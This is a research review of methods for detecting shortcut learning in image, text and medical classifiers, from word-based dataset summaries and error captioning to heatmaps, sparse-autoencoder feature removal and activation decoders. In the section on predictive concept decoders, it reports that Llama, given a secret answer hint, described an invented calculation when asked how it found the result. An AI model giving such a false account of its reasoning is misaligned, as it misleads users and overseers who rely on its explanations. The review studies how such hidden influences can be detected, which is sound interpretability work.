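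Averaging the weights over a class summarises its photographs. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers" ranked highly, and nearly half of the class's validation images showed purple flowers. Wang and colleagues had examined a network and found flowers among the scene features for the same class.

The best-known result comes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing terms in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the 600 photographs in the "woman" class and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

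This is a spurious correlation in the data, which a classifier may or may not have learned to use as a shortcut. Suppose that 7 of 600 photographs of men also showed swimwear. Swimwear would then make "woman" ten times as likely as "man", which adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while its absence would subtract only 0.11. These counts would be the same whether a classifier used the evidence fully or ignored it. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' two Waterbirds networks learned from the same photographs but differed greatly in worst-group accuracy. SpLiCE would give the same description of the training data for both.

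SpLiCE's words also leave out part of what CLIP encodes. Classifying with vectors rebuilt from these words was nearly as accurate as using CLIP's own, but the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors built from random dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly information that isn't meaningful content, such as lighting and camera angle. But a classifier can use lighting as a shortcut. SpLiCE does capture some photographic properties, as its words for individual pictures included "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

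Another method trains a classifier on the word weights, so each class direction has one entry per word. On CelebA, deleting the words for glasses lowered such a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 59% at detecting glasses and from 89% to 85% at detecting gender. Like Wong and colleagues' sparse layers, this is a new classifier, so deleting words shows what it uses, but not necessarily what the original classifier uses.

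### Captioning the mistakes

B2T, short for Bias-to-Text, looks at the images that a classifier gets wrong. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, run a captioning model on the misclassified images of each class and extract the most common keywords. CLIP then checks whether each keyword a fits the mistakes better than it fits the other images of the class:

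score(a) = average similarity of a to misclassified images − average similarity of a to correctly classified images

"Bird" fits both sets of waterbird images equally well, so it scores close to zero.

A high-scoring keyword describes something present in images the classifier got wrong, which is usually the opposite of the shortcut. For blond hair in CelebA, B2T found "man", which suggests that the classifier associates blond hair with women. For waterbirds, it found "bamboo forest" (3.61), "bamboo" (2.85) and "forest" (2.27). The published scores seem to be multiplied by 100, because each is a difference between two cosines, which can't exceed 2. B2T found "man", "forest" and "bamboo" with all five captioning models tested.

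The top keyword for landbirds was "seagull", at 3.10, ahead of "beach" at 2.45. Gulls are waterbirds, so the captioning model probably mislabeled landbirds as gulls because there was water behind them. It seems to have the same shortcut as the classifier being diagnosed. That did no harm here, since "seagull" still indicates a coastal background, but a caption could also hide a shortcut by naming the object that the background suggests.

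Kim, Mo and colleagues support the score by showing that it correlates at −0.95 with how well the classifier does on images that match a keyword. But the two quantities are almost the same, since both compare the keyword's similarity to correct and incorrect images. A strong correlation between them was therefore nearly inevitable.

Retraining gives better evidence. The researchers used the keywords and CLIP to sort the training images into groups, then trained a classifier to do well on the group where it performed worst.

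| Training | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Groups from B2T's keywords | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| True group labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The keywords worked as well as human labels and, on Waterbirds, slightly better than UNBOX's descriptions. They also changed when the classifier changed, which SpLiCE's words cannot do. After the classifier was trained with the true groups, "man" disappeared from the CelebA keywords and the score for "seagull" fell to 1.85.

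On larger datasets, only some of the keywords seem to indicate spurious correlations. CLIP tended to label ants as bees when the captions mentioned a flower, and horizontal bars as swings when they mentioned a playground. Both look like spurious correlations. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from countries with different incomes, the keyword for an ImageNet classifier's errors on stoves was "fire". An open fire is part of a traditional stove, so the more likely fault is that the classifier had seen too few such stoves. For images labelled "fly", the keyword was "bee" because some of them showed bees. A person has to tell these cases apart, as with BEE's lists.

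### When there are no mistakes to caption

B2T works only if the labelled images include some that break the correlation. In the two-feature example, a validation set with 100 waterbirds has about five on land, and the classifier gets about three of those wrong, so B2T has only about three captions to extract a keyword from. If every waterbird were on water, it would have none. Training images may not help either, because a large network can memorise the exceptions and classify them correctly.

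Harmful shortcuts are even harder to find this way because ImageNet has no class for feeders, so its validation set exposes few mistakes like those made on Neuhaus and colleagues' images of empty feeders.

Decoding doesn't depend on the classifier making mistakes. When Păduraru and colleagues removed every Waterbirds training image that broke the link between bird and background, BEE still selected concepts that mattered to the classifier. B2T relies on misclassified images, and it would have had almost none if the validation images came from the same pool. SpLiCE could still have detected the water, so decoding has no advantage here over counting words.

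### Wolves, horses and heatmaps

A heatmap shows which parts of a picture contributed to a prediction. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used the explanation method LIME to show that a network relied on the snowy background to recognise wolves. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites the wolf example as one of the demonstrations that made explanations look effective for finding shortcuts.

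The 2019 work introduced SpRAy, which looks for patterns across many heatmaps. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of the last layer and passes each share backwards until it reaches the pixels. If z_ij is what unit i contributes to the input of unit j, then unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_m z_mj) R_j

where R_j is the share that unit j has already received. Each layer's shares add up to the class score. SpRAy connects every heatmap to the ones most like it and divides the resulting network into clusters. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one way of reaching the answer. If half the zeros in a set of handwritten digits are red, for example, one cluster may contain the zeros that the classifier recognises by colour and another those it recognises by shape. A person looks at a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps.

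### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Finding a tag is much easier for someone who already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations could reveal them without that prior suspicion. They used hand X-rays with five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

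They confirmed the shortcut by adding the same feature to other images. A network counted as relying on the feature if more than 85% of the images it had assigned to other classes switched to the chosen class. A normal network had to stay below 10% for all three features and every class.

The experiments covered four kinds of heatmap, the concept test by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The heatmap experiments used a standard index of visual similarity, on which Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four kinds of heatmap.

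| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's heatmap and the tag's true position | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network's heatmap and the tag's true position | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' heatmaps, picture without a tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Shortcut network's heatmap and the true blurred area | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

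The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the simplest kind of heatmap matched the tag better in the normal network (0.76) than in the shortcut network (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a network relied on it. With blur, the heatmaps mostly failed even for someone who knew what to look for.

The third row covers the case in which the user has only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal the shortcut there. But the two networks' heatmaps did differ, since three of the four kinds of heatmap gave similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which count as weak on their own scale. To interpret that difference, we would need to know how similar the heatmaps of two normal networks are. The practical objection is stronger, because a user with one network has no normal counterpart to compare it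 with.

The concept test detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the shortcut and normal networks. This doesn't prove that the results were the same, but it gives users little help in detecting a shortcut. Influence functions worked only if the user chose a test picture that contained the planted feature and then noticed that feature in the top-ranked training images.

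ACE, a method that cuts pictures into segments and uses them as concepts, could in principle find a feature that nobody had named. But its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and didn't work for stripes or blur.

### Two hundred people and two hundred networks

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers. SmoothGrad is one of the four kinds of heatmap.

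| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or the concept test still gave it a median rating one point lower than the normal network, on a five-point scale. The explanations may have given them some reason to doubt it, but not enough to reject it. Medians on such a coarse scale don't support much more than that.

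Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. In their own toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, where a perfect heatmap scores 1.

Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained network has a shortcut. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for the final test. On pictures of simple shapes with a planted square, stripe or noise, the classifier was right 80–89% of the time when given influential images, 72–83% with heatmaps and 71–74% with extracted concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy with heatmaps was 84–90% even on pictures that lacked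 the planted feature, as long as they came from the class associated with it.

So the explanations often contain the information, but people fail to see it. The classifier had a large advantage, though, because it was trained on labelled explanations from networks with exactly the same planted feature, and a user facing an unknown shortcut would not have such training data.

### Which objections apply to decoding?

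Adebayo and colleagues did not test class-direction decoding, but several of their objections also apply to it. A decoder that generates free text or ranks hundreds of thousands of phrases spares the user most of the work of naming concepts. However, BEE, for instance, still can't rank a hospital tag that never appears in its captioning model's output.

A decoder might find blur more easily than a heatmap does. Blur covers a large area and has no outline, so a heatmap shows it poorly, but it is easy to describe in ordinary words, such as "blurry background". CLIP also seems to represent such properties, since SpLiCE's output includes "macro shot". Both methods would probably miss a faint pattern from one hospital's scanner.

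False alarms are a serious problem for decoding too. Concept-to-text's regression can add the concept of water to the direction of a classifier that uses only the bird, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes detected objects that had never appeared in their training images. A decoded word can therefore be a false alarm, like the highlighted tag in the normal network. Decoding several normal networks would show how often this happens, but studies of decoders rarely include a normal network.

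Decoding's clearest advantage over heatmaps seems to be that it doesn't need an image containing the shortcut. A heatmap can highlight a tag only in an image that has one, and the user must also look at the class associated with the tag. A class direction doesn't depend on the user's images, and going through all 1,000 ImageNet classes is feasible. The user still has to recognise that a decoded word points to a shortcut, which is easy for "firefighter" under "fire truck" but may take an expert for an X-ray.

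### Finding and fixing shortcuts with eight examples

The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, tests SpRAy and five repair methods when exceptions are very scarce. It uses five datasets, each with two classes and one known accompanying feature:

- Squares, where the class depends on a small square's brightness and the background's brightness accompanies it
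- CelebA Smiling, with a watermark whose opacity accompanies the smile
- CelebA Blond, with gender
- Camelyon17, with tissue images whose colour depends on the hospital
- Follicles, with images of ovarian follicles whose size accompanies their stage of growth

The first four come in two versions. In one, the feature matches the class in 98% of images. In the other, the feature is evenly split in one class and has the same value in 98% of the other class. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group has eight training and two validation images. The classifiers, all ResNet-18s, reached 77.5% to 99% accuracy on validation images but 51% to 87% on the test sets, most of which were balanced.

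The repair methods work in different ways. DFR is Kirichenko and colleagues' refitting of the last layer, and Group DRO is Sagawa and colleagues' training for the worst group. P-ClArC uses a concept direction v, of length 1, for the unwanted feature. It replaces each representation h with

h − (v · (h − m)) v

where m is the average representation of images without the feature. RR-ClArC instead trains the network further, with a penalty on its sensitivity to v. CFKD uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

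Averaging the published results over all nine versions, with true labels for the methods that need group labels, gives this ranking.

| Method | Average over the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest group average in six of the nine versions, and it was the only method that helped much on CelebA Blond. Both authors have also published on CFKD, so an independent replication would be useful. The comparison also favours CFKD because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, while the other methods had to learn from eight exceptions per rare group. DFR was at a particular disadvantage because it refitted the last layer on training images that the network had usually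 memorised already, whereas its inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen.

Even CFKD failed on one version of Camelyon17, where the group average stayed at 75.4%, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why. RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings. Choosing between settings was unreliable for most of the methods because, with two validation images in a rare group, a bad setting could look good by chance.

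SpRAy was the only method in the study for finding shortcuts. Its clusters gave usable group labels for five of the nine dataset versions, but for neither version of CelebA Blond. The labels were nearly perfect on Squares, but only 20% were right in one rare group of CelebA Smiling. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

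SpRAy may have found unknown shortcuts in some of the tests it failed. On CelebA Blond, it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. Delzer and Bender think both features had become correlated with the class by accident, but they had no labels to test this. Scoring a search for unknown shortcuts by whether it finds the known one can therefore count a discovery as a failure.

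### Has anyone compared them on the same hidden shortcuts?

None of these studies compares decoding, SpLiCE, B2T and heatmaps on the same hidden shortcuts. Cardozo and colleagues came closest, but they left out class directions and both word-based methods. Păduraru and colleagues compared concepts from BEE, B2T and SpLiCE only by how much they helped CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset whose background shortcut was already known. It is therefore still a guess that decoding finds shortcuts the other methods miss, though a reasonable one for shortcuts that cause no errors in the available images.

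Adebayo and colleagues' networks would suit such a comparison because their reliance on each feature is known and there are normal networks for counting false alarms. People who had not heard about the tag, stripes or blur could each see one method's output and list the shortcuts they suspect. Some planted features should be easy to put into words and others hard, since otherwise the choice of features would determine which method did best.

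| Approach | What it needs | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statistics (SpLiCE) | Photographs of the class and a vocabulary | What accompanies the class | Whether the classifier uses it |
| Errors (B2T) | Labelled images that break the correlation, and good captions | When the classifier fails | Shortcuts that cause no errors in those images |
| Heatmaps, including SpRAy | The network and pictures that contain the feature | Where the evidence lies in a picture | Blur and other features without a clear location |
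| Decoding a class direction | Usually the last layer, and a way to attach words to it | What may raise the class score, even if no available picture isolates it | Features that are hard to name |

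## Does the approach work for text and medical classifiers?

A text classifier can end in the same kind of last layer as an image classifier, so it can have class directions too. In text, the feature that accompanies a class may be a topic, a writing style, the length of the text, a name or a stock phrase, such as the "chest examination" that BEE found in notes on healthy patients. A style or topic runs through the whole text, so it can't be cut out like the background of an image. But words are easy to search for, so many shortcuts can be found without looking inside the classifier.

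### Writing each suspicion as a line of code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read batches of training texts without their labels and suggest surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. The line for negation, for example, checks for words such as "no" and "never". A second language model checks the code, and the method then discards near-duplicates.

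Their main experiment uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The language model produced 625 suggestions from 5,000 pairs, and 172 remained after cleaning. A statistical filter kept patterns linked to a label in two separate parts of the data, and the researchers took the top ten.

So far, the patterns are only spurious correlations. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove it without changing the correct label. The Python line confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

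The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models that the researchers trained as classifiers.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop in the label's probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
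| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

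BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The method found shortcuts based on shared words and negation without being told to look for them. This is reassuring, because earlier researchers had already found these shortcuts in this dataset.

A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee a shortcut, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row, but that row is poor evidence for it. Its 7.4-point drop is larger than the 6.8-point drop that counted as a shortcut for BERT. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the drop may have failed the significance test for lack of examples.

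Some of the 15-point drop could also come from odd wording, because GPT-4o may have to rephrase most of a sentence to leave at most two shared words. A useful control would be to rephrase the sentence just as heavily while keeping the shared words.

### When is a word part of the class?

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, seven of the ten patterns concerned identity, such as words for religions or ethnic groups. Removing the religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points, but figures like this overstate the effect of each pattern because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment at once. If a comment mentioned a religion and contained an insult, the whole drop counted towards both. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

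The largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so these words look like an object feature. The edits were supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, and 94 of the 100 that the researchers audited did, but an edit can make a comment milder without changing its label.

The film reviews in SST-2 and IMDB gave the opposite result. All the patterns there were words of praise or criticism. The researchers could test 13 of them and found that BERT used none. They take this as a sign that the test works, since such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the test can't show whether BERT relies on sentiment words. An edit that preserves the sentiment can replace one negative word with another, and a classifier that relied entirely on such words would still give the same answer.

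The patterns can also serve as group labels for retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava refitted BERT's last layer on CivilComments with balanced groups, using patterns from several sources. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among 16 combinations of label and identity.

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Single words most strongly linked to the label | 64.8% |
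| Language model's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.1% |
| Single words, after the same statistical filter | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

The last figure is about as good as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human labels. Testing whether BERT used each pattern made little difference, since keeping all ten patterns gave 70.7%, a change within the variation between training runs. The ranking also depends on the retraining method. With a different method, single words reached 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns only 66.0%.

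UNMASK doesn't decode anything inside the classifier, but it can find patterns that a decoder would probably miss. For example, it can find that two sentences share many words, which is a relation between texts that has no obvious entry in a list of phrases like BEE's. A decoder can also find patterns that UNMASK would probably miss, such as topic and style, which Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge are hard to write as a true-or-false line of code.

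### Professors, nurses and gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, examined the model's internals instead. They trained a linear classifier on the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict profession from professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so no one could tell from the labels alone whether the classifier was supposed to learn profession or gender.

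Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations at each layer into features. It estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) by imagining that the feature is switched off:

change in loss ≈ −(feature's activation) × (average slope of the loss)

The slope is how quickly the loss changes with a feature's activation. The method averages the slope at ten points between the activation's actual value and zero, which is much faster than switching off thousands of features one at a time.

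The estimate picked out 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that most activated each one and judged 55 of the features, such as those that promote female-associated words, irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
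|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons most responsible for gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features most responsible for gender removed | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the original biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. After SHIFT, its answers agreed with gender only slightly more often than chance. Two other methods in the table, one removing neurons and the other removing the features most responsible for gender, used the balanced labels to choose what to remove. SHIFT had the best worst-group accuracy of the three without using those labels. The result after extra training is particularly convincing because the training used the same skewed biographies, so the classifier could have relearned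 gender if enough information about it had remained.

This result is consistent with the rule that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without extra assumptions, because SHIFT uses information from outside the biographies. The researchers interpreted the features on a large collection of general text, where gender and profession are far from perfectly correlated, and they already knew that the task was to predict profession.

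The researchers also knew that gender was the problem, because they had built the dataset that way. The experiment therefore doesn't test their claim that SHIFT works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance. A better test would give the 67 features to people who know only that the classifier predicts professions.

### What later work found about sparse autoencoders

Later researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model and extended the experiment to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Scores with and without the language model's judgement correlated at 0.81, which suggested that the judge could be left out. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, scores the result as

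(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the right concept − original accuracy)

With Marks and colleagues' figures, SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and removing neurons would score 0.44.

The automatic version is a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built artificial activations from known features so he could include a perfect dictionary. When the test removed the ten features most associated with the unwanted concept, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64). On a real language model, the 500-feature score also fell as the autoencoders trained for longer.

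One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of features. If a perfect dictionary stores gender in one feature, removing ten also deletes nine that don't encode it. Chanin's result doesn't undermine the experiment by Marks and colleagues, who chose features by reading them, but it does undermine claims that a new autoencoder is better because it scores well on this test. For example, *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher scores on Pythia-160M and mixed ones on Gemma-2-2B, but these scores are weak evidence for or against its method.

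Finding shortcuts may not require an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found autoencoders promising for identifying spurious correlations, but then got similar results with simpler methods. The features an autoencoder learns may also depend on chance. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. Someone who repeated SHIFT with a new autoencoder would therefore have to read a largely new set of features.

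In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) list several such problems. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the effect can differ between similar inputs, and different features can seem to explain the same behaviour. They cite one case where a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, didn't carry over to web text.

They also describe how removing a gender feature could fail. If an autoencoder learned from text in which gender and profession always matched, one feature might represent both, and it might behave differently on text where they didn't match. This is a thought experiment, not a measured failure of SHIFT. Interpreting the features on general text makes the problem less likely, but a company that trained an autoencoder only on its own skewed data could well encounter it.

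### Spanish code and English prose

In SHIFT's biographies, the classifier could have learned either gender or profession, and it mostly learned gender. To test what determines the choice, researchers in a 2026 experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The fine-tuned model, with all its weights adjusted in training, sorted the new passages by language. When the prompt asked it to distinguish code from prose, it sorted them that way instead, but a probe on the model's activations didn't make this switch.

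They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including tone, jargon and lying. They gave each feature a single number for its strength, and the difference between two features' strengths predicted which would win in 92.4% of held-out pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

For probes, there is a simple explanation. Suppose that changing the language moves the average representation by a in one direction or the other, and changing between code and prose moves it by b. Spanish code then lies at a + b and English prose at −(a + b), so the probe's direction is roughly a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, and its score is

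(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. The probe's direction contains both features, but the longer one determines the class whenever the two favor different classes. A decoder that returned only "code" would therefore mislead people about what the probe does.

Fine-tuned models were harder to predict from their activations. The two rankings of the 37 features correlated at only 0.63, and a single random string in a passage influenced the fine-tuned model far more than expected from its effect on the average activations. The researchers think the fine-tuned model can attend to the string directly, while averaging over the passage dilutes its effect. Probing the original model is therefore not a reliable way to find which shortcut a fine-tuned classifier uses.

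Lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest features. One model was fine-tuned on data where lying appeared only in emotional passages. It then classified an unemotional passage as truthful, even though every sentence in it was false. Adding a third combination of the two features to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, corrected the model's classification of the fourth combination in 69% of feature pairs.

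Language models wrote most of the passages, and the two features always matched in training, so real datasets may behave differently. AI systems also ran the experiments, and nobody reviewed their code in detail. The human researcher thought there was about an 80% chance that the overall picture was right.

### Training a model to read activations

Fixed lists of phrases and features limit what a person can find. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. An encoder first compares the activations at each word, or part of a word, with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 strongest matches. A decoder, an adapted copy of the model under study, then receives only those 16 and a question in plain English.

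The encoder and decoder first train together by predicting how web texts continue, which needs no human labels. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions. The decoder then trains on questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is employed.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers), secret hints, artificially injected concepts and user attributes. None of these is a shortcut that a classifier learned from skewed data, though the hints come closest. In that test, the researchers asked Llama for a very large prime number and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked how it had found the number, Llama's answers tended to describe a clever but invented calculation, whereas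 the decoder's output often mentioned the hint.

This is useful, but the hint was in the prompt, so the decoder could have reported it even if Llama didn't use it. A control would be to add the same hint to questions Llama can already answer. Also, the best results came from passing the full activations to the decoder, which removes the short list of concepts a person could check.

Another of their cases looks more like a learned shortcut. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the mistake. Only about 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times or dates, so someone who queried it once would probably have missed the explanation. A direct test would be to train Llama on Marks and colleagues' biographies and query the decoder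 about what the classifier relies on.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Medical images often contain traces of how they were taken. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, some benign lesions have coloured calibration patches beside them. These patches were already in the collection, unlike the timestamps that Pahde and colleagues added to melanoma photographs for an experiment.

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, found the patches with a model that describes images. The model writes 16 descriptions of each training photograph, and CLIP scores each description by how much better it matches its own photograph than the others in the batch, so a description that would suit any photograph scores poorly. The model is then trained to prefer higher-scoring descriptions, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

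It was trained on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals, and the researchers then applied it to 29,967 skin images without further training. Its descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although it had been given no information about patches. Like SpLiCE, it describes the images, not the classifier, so this finding alone is a spurious correlation in the images.

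To test for a shortcut, the researchers inserted a patch into malignant images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then misclassified 74.9% of them, which is strong evidence that it relied on the patches. They removed 6,463 training images flagged using the concepts and retrained the last layer, which lowered this error rate to 59.9%.

The researchers discovered the spurious correlation without patch labels, but they used the known group of patched images to choose which ten clusters of concepts to filter on for the repair. Someone without those labels would have to read the list of clusters and recognise that a green circle is not part of a lesion, which seems easy enough here.

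The reliance on patches may also have fallen less than the 15-point improvement suggests. The patched images were all benign, so removing them raised the share of malignant images in the training data. This alone would make a classifier more likely to predict "malignant", and so less likely to switch to "benign" when a patch appears. Removing an equal number of benign images without patches instead would show how much of the improvement came from the change in class balance.

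Even taken at face value, 59.9% is a high error rate. The filter found 83.4% of the patched images, and 95.5% of the images it flagged had patches. If those figures describe the training set, about 1,200 patched images remained, which may be enough for the classifier to learn the shortcut again.

### Expert review of X-ray classifiers

Many shortcuts in X-rays would take a radiologist to recognise, whereas anyone can see a coloured sticker. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study of knee arthritis that used a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts chosen by experts and bases its answer on them. The model's performance improved significantly after experts edited its predictions.

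This shows that experts can correct a model through named concepts. Finding an unknown shortcut is a different task, because a list of the signs of arthritis wouldn't include a hospital tag. The tag could also affect the model's prediction of a legitimate sign, and an expert reading the list would see only the sign's familiar name. Radiologists would be suitable readers for the blind comparison suggested earlier, which could use Adebayo and colleagues' X-ray networks.
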